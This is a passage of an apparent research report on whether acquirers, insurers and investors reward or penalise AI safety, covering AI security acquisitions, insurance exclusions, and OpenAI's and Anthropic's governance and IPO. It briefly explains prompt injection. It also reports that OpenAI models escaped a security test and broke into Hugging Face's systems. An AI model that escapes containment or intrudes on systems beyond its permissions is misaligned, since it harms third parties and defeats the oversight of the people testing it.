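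Competition between bidders also reduces any discount. Milbank (2025), a law firm writing about the Asia-Pacific region, reports that observers see a "scarcity premium" for AI companies, because few have distinctive models, data or specialist teams. A buyer who insists on $6 million off may lose the company to another bidder. Some buyers hire a company's key people instead of acquiring it, which lets them leave most of its old liabilities behind. The price they pay is therefore a poor measure of how safe the company's products were.

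### The closest case: Cruise

There is no well-documented case of a buyer paying less for a company because of a known AI safety failure. The closest case is Cruise, the driverless-taxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), which was partly owned by employees and other investors.

After its October 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise told employees that an outside valuer had cut its estimate of their shares from $24.27 to $11.80 in one quarter, as Bensinger (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes*. By then, Cruise had stopped testing on public roads and cut a quarter of its jobs. A Cruise executive told staff that the company would now take longer to reach large-scale commercial service. Because no buyer had negotiated the price, the 51% fall is a valuer's estimate of what a safety failure can cost, rather than evidence of what an acquirer would pay.

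In February 2025 GM bought out the other shareholders for what General Motors' *Form 10-Q* (2025) calls "an insignificant amount". The accounts show that GM paid $29 million for stakes it had carried on its books at $567 million, or about 5% of their book value.

Most of that gap probably reflects GM's decision two months earlier to stop funding driverless taxis. Panday (2024), in *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, reports that GM cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The crash had delayed Cruise further and made its competitors harder to catch, so it may have contributed to the decision, but Cruise might have closed even without the crash. The minority shareholders were also in a weak position because GM controlled the company and had just ended its main business.

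Other buyers may have lowered their offers for unsafe companies. Buyers and sellers in private deals rarely disclose how the price changed during negotiations, and a company with a dangerous product may never receive an offer. The lack of a public case is therefore only weak evidence that buyers ignore safety.

### Paying for AI security

Buyers have spent heavily on companies that help others use AI securely. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight acquisitions in the 18 months to autumn 2025, worth about $2.6 billion in total, though several of the prices are estimates.

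| Buyer | Company bought | Price | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launch an AI security product |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million | Check AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Control how companies use AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | Add safeguards to running AI systems |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detect and respond to threats to AI |
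| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million | Monitor staff use of generative AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Protect AI models while they run |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million | Find weaknesses attackers could use |

At least one acquirer, Palo Alto Networks, appears to have paid well above an earlier valuation for Protect AI, which sells security for AI systems. SecurityWeek cites press estimates of $650–700 million, whereas investors had valued the company at $400 million in August 2024. In its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Palo Alto said that the resulting product, Prisma AIRS, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters of general release. That revenue shows that companies will pay to protect their AI systems, although some of it is due to Palo Alto's existing customers and sales staff.

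Check Point bought three more startups in the first months of 2026, according to Channel Insider's *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security*. Infosecurity (2026) reports that the data company Databricks bought two that year to support a new security product.

OpenAI, an AI developer, joined the buyers in March 2026 when it agreed to acquire Promptfoo, whose software simulates attacks on AI models and agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Promptfoo was reportedly valued at $86 million in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

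These buyers were paying mainly for protection against attackers and data leaks. In a typical attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. Alignment deals with systems that misbehave even though nobody has tampered with them.

Some security tools also protect against an AI's own mistakes. For example, a safeguard that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files works whether or not an attacker tricked the agent. Testing software like Promptfoo's can also reveal faults unrelated to attacks. But these tools limit or detect bad behaviour, while alignment research tries to change what the system is disposed to do. None of the eight companies on Forrester's list was bought for alignment research, partly because much of that research takes place inside AI developers, universities and non-profits,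 which a security company cannot buy.

Forrester also says that, most importantly, the buyers wanted to avoid being the only large security company "without an AI security story". That supports the view that markets reward appearances, although a company that only wanted a story could have found one without spending $650 million on an acquisition.

The evidence from acquisitions best fits the view that markets penalize a company only for harm that costs the company money. Buyers investigate the AI problems that could cost them money, and security companies buy products that protect paying customers. Warranty insurers could provide a better test, because they see buyers' investigations and the final contracts for hundreds of deals. They could report how much the price or escrow changed after a buyer found that an AI system was dangerous, and separate dangers to customers from dangers to strangers.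 If buyers demanded as large a discount for dangers to strangers who could never sue as for dangers to customers, the company's own losses could not explain the discount for dangers to strangers.

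## Whether insurers price AI safety or refuse to cover it

Insurers set a price before anything goes wrong, so they can reward precautions that shareholders would never notice, but few have done so for AI. Most have covered AI losses under ordinary policies without charging extra for them, and many have recently obtained permission to stop covering them.

### How a premium can reward safety

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an AI failure that would cost it $10 million. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year. An insurer that adds 40% for its costs and profit would charge $140,000 a year to cover that risk.

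If the company then introduces controls that halve the chance of a failure, such as having staff check the AI system's riskiest decisions, the expected loss falls to $50,000 and the premium to $70,000. The controls pay for themselves if they cost less than the $70,000 saved on the premium.

The insurer can offer that discount only if it can tell which customers have the controls. If half of them do but it can't identify which half, it has to charge everyone the average premium.

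| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $10 million loss | 0.5% | 1% |
| Premium if the insurer can see the controls | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| Premium if it cannot | $105,000 | $105,000 |

Careful companies now pay $35,000 too much, and some will go without insurance. The customers who stay are riskier on average, so the insurer has to raise its price, which drives away more of the careful ones. Economists call this adverse selection. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, treats insurers' inability to see how customers use AI as the most basic obstacle to insuring it.

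Insurance also weakens a company's reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers can respond with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. With a $2 million deductible, the company in the example would save $10,000 a year by halving its risk, even if the insurer never noticed. That is still much less than the $70,000 discount.

Insurers can also inspect their customers, but no insurer will spend $100,000 on an inspection to set a $70,000 premium, so a small firm with a chatbot can expect a questionnaire at most. People in the industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

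### One flaw, a hundred claims

Insurers deal with uncertainty about any one customer by covering many. With 1,000 policies like the one above, an insurer collects $140 million a year and expects ten failures, costing $100 million. If the failures are independent, it will see 20 or more in a year only about once every 300 years.

AI failures at different companies may not be independent, because many companies run the same few models. If a flaw in one model causes losses at 100 of the insurer's 1,000 customers, the insurer owes $1 billion, about seven times the premiums it collected that year.

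This can be a problem even if the average risk is no higher. Suppose such a flaw appears once every ten years on average and nothing else goes wrong. Each customer still has a 1% yearly chance of a loss, and expected claims are still $100 million a year. But the insurer now needs at least $860 million of extra capital to survive a year when the flaw appears. If the investors who supply it want a 10% return, that adds $86,000 to each customer's premium. A customer's own testing may do little to reduce this charge, since the flaw is in its supplier's model.

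Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". One mistake can also cause many losses within a single company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

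Insurers have survived failures that hit many policyholders at once. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at many businesses. Trout cites estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses and early reports that premiums did not rise much afterwards. A flaw in a widely used AI model could cost more, but nobody has good data on how much.

The cost of a typical AI loss is unclear. CSIS lists a C$812 award against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice, a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These losses are too different for an average to mean much. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and found that the technology failed three, including those for the maximum possible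 loss and for how much the insurer can know about its customer.

### Covering AI without charging for it

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". A company whose chatbot injured someone could claim on its general liability policy much as if an employee had caused the injury.

Silent cover gives companies little reason to make their AI safer, because the insurer did not consider AI when setting the price. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. CSIS, which reports both findings, also cites an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence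 Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. AIUC sells explicit AI insurance and employs Trout.

### What the new exclusions remove

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each.

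| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI | Example of a claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A chatbot's instructions cause a fire |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and finished work | A part designed with generative AI breaks after sale |

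The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A camera system that only flags defective parts might therefore fall outside this definition, though lawyers could argue about what counts as a response.

The words "arising out of" make the exclusions broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, quotes an insurance researcher who warns that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for the project if that estimate contributed to a claim, however carefully the builder had checked it.

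The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and officers, professionals, and managers of pension plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text, which excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. It also excludes claims that a company had poor AI policies or training, failed to spot someone else's AI-generated content, or made false statements about its AI. Directors whose policy has this exclusion would have no cover under it for a shareholder suit over AI washing, so exaggerating their company's use of AI would become riskier for them.

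An exclusion gives careful companies no discount, but it can still strengthen their reason to be careful. The company that could halve its 1% chance of a $10 million loss gains nothing by adopting better controls if it has full insurance and its insurer can't see them. If its policy excludes AI, the same controls save it $50,000 a year in expected losses. But a company with $1 million in assets would save only $5,000, because it could pay at most $1 million of the loss, and its victims would go uncompensated for the remainder.

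### Permission to exclude and actual use

American insurers usually need approval from state regulators to change their standard policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those that asked to exclude AI. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to reporting by The Information, summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

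Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state filings of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same count. However, an insurer can attach one approved exclusion to thousands of policies or to none, so the number of filings doesn't show how many policies carry an exclusion.

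Much less is known about how often insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expected rapid adoption but said the extent might not be clear until customers renewed their policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. But some insurers in the surplus lines market, which handles unusual risks under looser state rules, were already using AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

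Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI by September. Competition may be discouraging them from excluding it. McMullin said that almost every business now uses AI, so a policy that excludes it is harder to sell, and some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

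A chart in the CSIS paper pairs 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This does not show that 80% of AI losses are uninsured, because many of the policies were never meant to cover the risk they are paired with, and a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss.

Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an obvious exclusion. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes insurers that narrow their definitions or ask new questions on application forms. It calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks so far, although cyber policies were designed for hacks and data leaks and may not cover harm from what an AI system tells people.

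### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers now sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly promises to pay for stated AI losses. CSIS describes several products.

| Seller | What the insurance covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed level of accuracy |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, misuse of others' content and breaches of the EU AI Act |
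| Testudo | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI |

Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, either of which would be enough for the $10 million loss in the example. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven existing products. But the market is still small. Small contractors usually buy policies on terms approved by state regulators, and Rosanes reports that no insurer offers a replacement for the excluded cover on such terms.

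In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. For a company that pays $50,000 for liability insurance, that means at least $5,000 extra. This may not buy much cover, since insuring against even a 1% chance of a $10 million loss costs $140,000.

Insurers differ in what they require applicants to show. Munich Re evaluates the AI system, agrees with the customer on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system later does worse. Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern their AI. AXA XL covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, partly because an insurer can check such a company more easily than one that rents a model it can't inspect.

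These checks seem to affect whether a company can get cover more than they affect its premium. Beazley's questions are a condition of cover, and there is little public evidence that better test results lower premiums. Trout expects premiums to depend heavily on things insurers can easily verify, such as a company's size and industry. Insurers could still require safeguards, as cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication.

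Companies have less incentive to reduce risk when insurers only set a minimum safety standard than when premiums vary with risk. Suppose an insurer covers only companies whose yearly chance of a $10 million loss is 1% or less. A company at 2% has a strong reason to get down to 1%. Halving its risk again would lower its premium by $70,000 a year if the insurer priced by risk, but wouldn't lower it at all if every covered company paid the same.

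Affirmative cover may also help a company's customers tell safe products from unsafe ones. Trout argues that an insurer's approval should be harder to get with paperwork alone than an ordinary certificate, because an insurer that approves a careless company has to pay that company's claims. Trout also sees a market for such approval emerging. The approval is most useful to customers if the insurer keeps a large share of the risk, inspects the product and covers the failures they worry about.

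### How frontier developers insure themselves

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times that amount, from its own funds. Kalinich told the newspaper that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity, meaning capital that insurers are willing to commit, to cover developers of AI models.

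According to CSIS, both companies have explored captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy some cover from outside insurers, but the developer still bears any loss those insurers don't cover. The developer therefore has a reason to be careful, but it gains no independent inspector, and a captive is unlikely to overrule managers who think a risk is small.

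Developers also shift losses to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a fault in the model could recover at most 2% of its loss. The main exception is that several developers protect their customers against copyright and other intellectual property claims.

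If the customer's own insurer excludes AI, the customer bears the remaining losses. That gives it a strong reason to demand a safer model, but it has few developers to choose from, and even large customers report accepting terms they would refuse from other suppliers.

A contract can't limit what a developer owes to people who never signed it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for the wider community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. After the break-in, security chiefs were advised to check how their insurance defines a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may not pay for damage caused by a rogue AI agent. ISO was already drafting exclusions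 for AI agents.

### When insurers make an industry safer

According to Trout, whether insurance would make AI safer depends on how badly companies' incentives fall short without it and whether insurers would do enough to correct them.

Insurers can do less to improve safety when customers already punish bad products, such as chatbots that often invent facts, than when the risk is a rare disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

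Trout finds several problems with how frontier developers approach such disasters. They are racing for market share, and competitors can copy their safety research for free. One company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, and because that reputation is shared, each company has too little reason to protect it. Founders of young technology companies also tend to be optimistic and underestimate rare dangers. An insurer could counter these problems by charging developers for the risk now.

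Trout expects insurers to make a serious effort to prevent harm only under certain conditions. They need to cover a few large customers, so that inspections are worth the cost. They also need to face losses big enough to threaten them, since an insurer with small policies can wait for claims and adjust its prices. The law needs to make clear who has to pay, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help customers win lawsuits than to help them prevent harm. Specialised insurers tend to do best, especially mutuals, which their customers own.

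Nuclear insurance is the closest thing to a model for pricing AI safety. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

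Insurers have a mixed record. Nuclear plants already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers price uncertain dangers fairly well once they know to look for them, but fail when a danger is entirely new. AI disasters are hard to classify this way because experts have described many of them in detail, but none has happened.

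Research on pollution insurance supports the distinction between small and large risks. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution but reduced the risk of severe accidents such as leaks from storage tanks.

### Could a developer escape paying?

Shavell showed that a company that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Many advocates of compulsory insurance for AI developers make this their main argument. Trout tested this argument by asking which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

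Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they were losing money but might have been able to raise more from investors. The figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since shown that it can pay at least $1.5 billion.

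Trout had considered this the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that other problems matter more. Part of the reasoning is a thought experiment about whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout thinks they would not. That is a plausible guess about two people, but it is not evidence about how companies respond to liability.

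The result also depends on the $20 billion figure, which reflects what insurers can cover rather than how much harm an AI system could do. A company with $300 billion in assets could pay for a $20 billion accident fifteen times over, but it could pay for at most a tenth of the harm from a $3 trillion accident.

Insurers are unlikely to offer the cover Trout wants on their own. Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount covered. Cover of $300 million would cost $18–30 million a year. With the 40% margin from the earlier example, those prices imply a 4–7% yearly chance of a full payout, though insurers would also be charging extra for their uncertainty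 about the risk.

Trout therefore proposes a law that would require the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks and ban them from using captives for it. Developers could form a mutual, or the government could make insurers pool the risk. Trout thinks a broader requirement with low limits would do little good, because large developers would insure themselves and insurers would exclude the worst disasters. Trout's employer, AIUC, did not fund the research.

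### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the most relevant test because insurers faced similar difficulties with a new technology, criminals who changed their methods, and customers whose precautions were hard to see. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff studied the record of cyber insurance for lessons about AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

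CSIS summarises research which found that cyber insurance had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and coverage, but their security requirements stayed shallow and were unevenly enforced. They also routinely reimbursed customers who paid ransoms to hackers, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Some insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches from being disclosed. This can reduce a company's legal liability, but it makes it harder for others to learn from the failure.

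Trout replies that insurers have priced cyber risk well overall. In 2017, a year with two very large attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums. As Trout partly concedes, this doesn't answer the objection. An insurer can make a steady profit by charging large companies more than small ones, without knowing which of two similar companies is better protected. Its premiums then give neither company a reason to improve its security.

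AI may be even harder to insure. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, helped by data from several very large breaches. AI models change every few months, so last year's claims may be of little use in predicting losses from this year's product.

The lawsuits that worry insurers are also often about patents or copyright rather than accidents. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%, Insurance Journal reports. An insurer facing those claims would benefit more from checking a developer's rights to its training data than from testing whether its model is dangerous.

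### Regulating by withdrawal

Insurers can shape an industry without any new law. American fire insurers helped create the building codes that most towns now use, and they charge less where towns enforce them. CSIS argues that insurers are now regulating AI more crudely, by withdrawing. They are securing the right to refuse cover to everyone, instead of offering it to companies that adopt certain safeguards. Many businesses can't operate without insurance, so this could stop careful and careless companies alike from using AI.

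A blanket exclusion would reduce AI accidents only by reducing the use of AI. A hospital that had tested its diagnostic system for a year would face the same exclusion as one that had just installed it. CSIS wants the government to collect data on AI incidents, license independent organisations to check companies' safeguards, and prepare to share the cost of the largest losses. The first two measures would help insurers see the safeguards they are supposed to reward. Sharing losses could give companies less reason to be careful unless the government charged for the risk.

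The argument depends on how widely insurers use their exclusions, and so far the evidence shows mainly that they are allowed to use them. CSIS also judges insurance largely by whether it speeds up AI adoption, but a slower rollout might hurt businesses and still prevent some harm.

The evidence from insurance so far seems to fit the view that markets charge companies only for harm that costs those companies money, since a liability insurer loses money only when its customer has to pay. It does not support the view that markets already charge companies for weak AI safety, except perhaps in the small market for affirmative cover. Governance questionnaires may also let companies get cover by producing the right documents.

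Insurers could answer much of this question from their own records by comparing the premiums they quoted to companies of similar size in the same industry whose AI systems scored differently on safety tests. If a company that had halved its risk paid close to half as much, that would be strong evidence that insurers reward safety. It would take longer to show that the companies charged lower premiums had fewer failures. Researchers would need a year of records from nearly 5,000 companies in each group to distinguish a 0.5% yearly chance of failure from a 1% chance.

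## How investors have treated the leading AI developers

Insurers will cover only a small part of what a frontier developer could lose, so its shareholders bear most of the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals keep raising money, which has given investors several chances to respond to safety failures and promises. Anthropic's shares have also traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026.

### Why a private valuation is weak evidence

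A private company gets a new price only when it raises money or lets its staff sell shares, perhaps once or twice a year, and much else about the company changes in between. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its growth would raise that to $250 billion by the next funding round. If a safety failure takes 5% off, investors will value it at $237.5 billion, and newspapers will report that its value has more than doubled. To detect the $12.5 billion loss, an outsider would need to compare it with a developer that had the same growth but no failure. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and no two are similar enough for that comparison.

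The investors who set the price in a private funding round are also unusual, because anyone who thinks the company is reckless just stays out. Unlike a trader in listed shares, that person has no easy way to bet against the company.

Private investors often buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold. Suppose an investor puts $5 billion into a company valued at $100 billion, and a disaster later forces a sale for $20 billion. A 5% stake in ordinary shares would fetch at most $1 billion, but the preferred investor could still collect the full $5 billion, as long as other investors' claims don't come first. Such an investor has little reason to ask for a lower share price because of the risk of a failure that would destroy four-fifths of the company's value.

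### OpenAI's investors bring back Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a non-profit controlled the company and its investors had no votes on the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees also had money at stake, because the venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors behind his dismissal left the board.

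The dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI shows that investors with no legal power over a board can help reverse its decision if they supply the company's money and computers and can hire its staff. That matters for any developer whose safety depends on an independent board. The dispute is much weaker evidence that investors oppose safety. WilmerHale later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and even investors who cared a great deal about safety might not have wanted OpenAI to collapse over a weekend.

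### A safety team closes and the valuation rises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

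Five months later, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, 83% more than in the staff share sale. It is hard to tell whether the closure lowered that valuation, because OpenAI's annual revenue had more than doubled, from roughly $1.6 billion to $3.7 billion. If the valuation had grown as fast as revenue, it would have reached almost $200 billion. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, so the shortfall is not clear evidence of a safety penalty.

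The closure might even have pleased some investors. Reserving a fifth of a developer's computing power for safety is very expensive, and a company that stops doing so can train or sell more.

### What OpenAI's investors did bargain for

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits (at 100 times their money for the earliest ones), and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation. The round could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

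The terms in this case are public, which is unusual. Investors were willing to withhold $20 billion over limits on their returns, which shows how much pressure they can apply when they care about an issue. No comparable public term made funding depend on a safety test.

OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%.

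The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge OpenAI's restructuring and used it to obtain safety terms, which the investors accepted. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee also kept its authority to stop a release.

Earlier that month, investors had bought $6.6 billion of staff shares at a valuation of $500 billion. They already knew that a restructuring was close, so the price doesn't show how much they valued either the safety terms or the removal of the caps.

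### The states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users.

The suits against OpenAI are a good example of harm that might also hurt the company, since many of the alleged victims were its own users. But OpenAI had no listed shares, so the suits could not cause an immediate fall in its share price. If investors expected the suits to cost $5 billion, that would be 1% of OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, too small a difference to detect in a later funding round. The suits would be better evidence of how investors respond if they led to changes in OpenAI's funding terms, such as a reserve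 for damages or a right for investors to see its safety tests.

### What Anthropic asked public investors to accept

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, is a better test because it has told the public what its investors are buying. It describes its structure as novel on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public.

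Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Ordinary buyers get Class A shares, which carry one vote each and less power than the special classes of shares.

| Share class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and others | One per share | Yes |
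| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |

The trust's members are meant to have no financial stake and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Its majority on the board could approve a costly delay even if every public shareholder objected. Those shareholders also could not outvote the founders on other matters.

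Before the filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to humanity could lead some investors to discount the shares. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 in its scorecard and said the score could fall as far as 5.5 but rise only to 8.5 once the details were public. PitchBook's open questions were about who would control the company, such as whether the founders would get extra votes, rather than how safe its models were.

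Strong demand from investors then let Anthropic sell more shares than it had first proposed, at a higher price. When it launched its roadshow on 10 November 2026, it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion the rocket company SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

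### Did the limits cost investors anything?

Investors may have knowingly given up control to a company that puts safety first. The terms were on the first page, and investors still paid more than the top of the price range.

Investors may instead have wanted a share of a fast-growing business and thought the limits would cost them little. They already accept control by founders at Alphabet and Meta. The duty to the public is hard to enforce, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it, not the people a product harms.

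The trust may also be weaker than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It would gain power once enough founders had left, but he sees it as a body for good governance, with no special focus on AI safety. He also thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety, and notes that the company does not plan to slow frontier development unilaterally. An investor who believed all this would see little reason to ask for a discount.

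The share price can't show whether buyers paid less because of the limits. If they expected the limits to cost them 1% of future profits, they would have wanted roughly 80 cents off each share, but the bankers' own estimate of the right price had a range of $8 and was still too low by at least $5.

The fall in Anthropic's expected value before its IPO is weak evidence of how investors treat safety. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people had floated $2 trillion only weeks earlier. Anthropic published its governance terms during those weeks, but AI shares were also falling, so the drop may not have been a reaction to the terms.

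Some of the largest investors also had reasons to invest that were unrelated to governance. Amazon and Google were set to own more than a quarter of Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*), and both sell it computing power. Companies in the AI chip industry agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, including $121 billion with Google's cloud business. A supplier that invests in such a large customer helps fund its own future sales, so it may be willing to invest even if it expects a modest return on the shares.

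### Nearly 70,000 words of risk

Anthropic devotes 69,800 words of its prospectus, about 30% of the total, to risks. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the journalist Beatrice Nolan identifies several risks that are unusual for a company selling shares.

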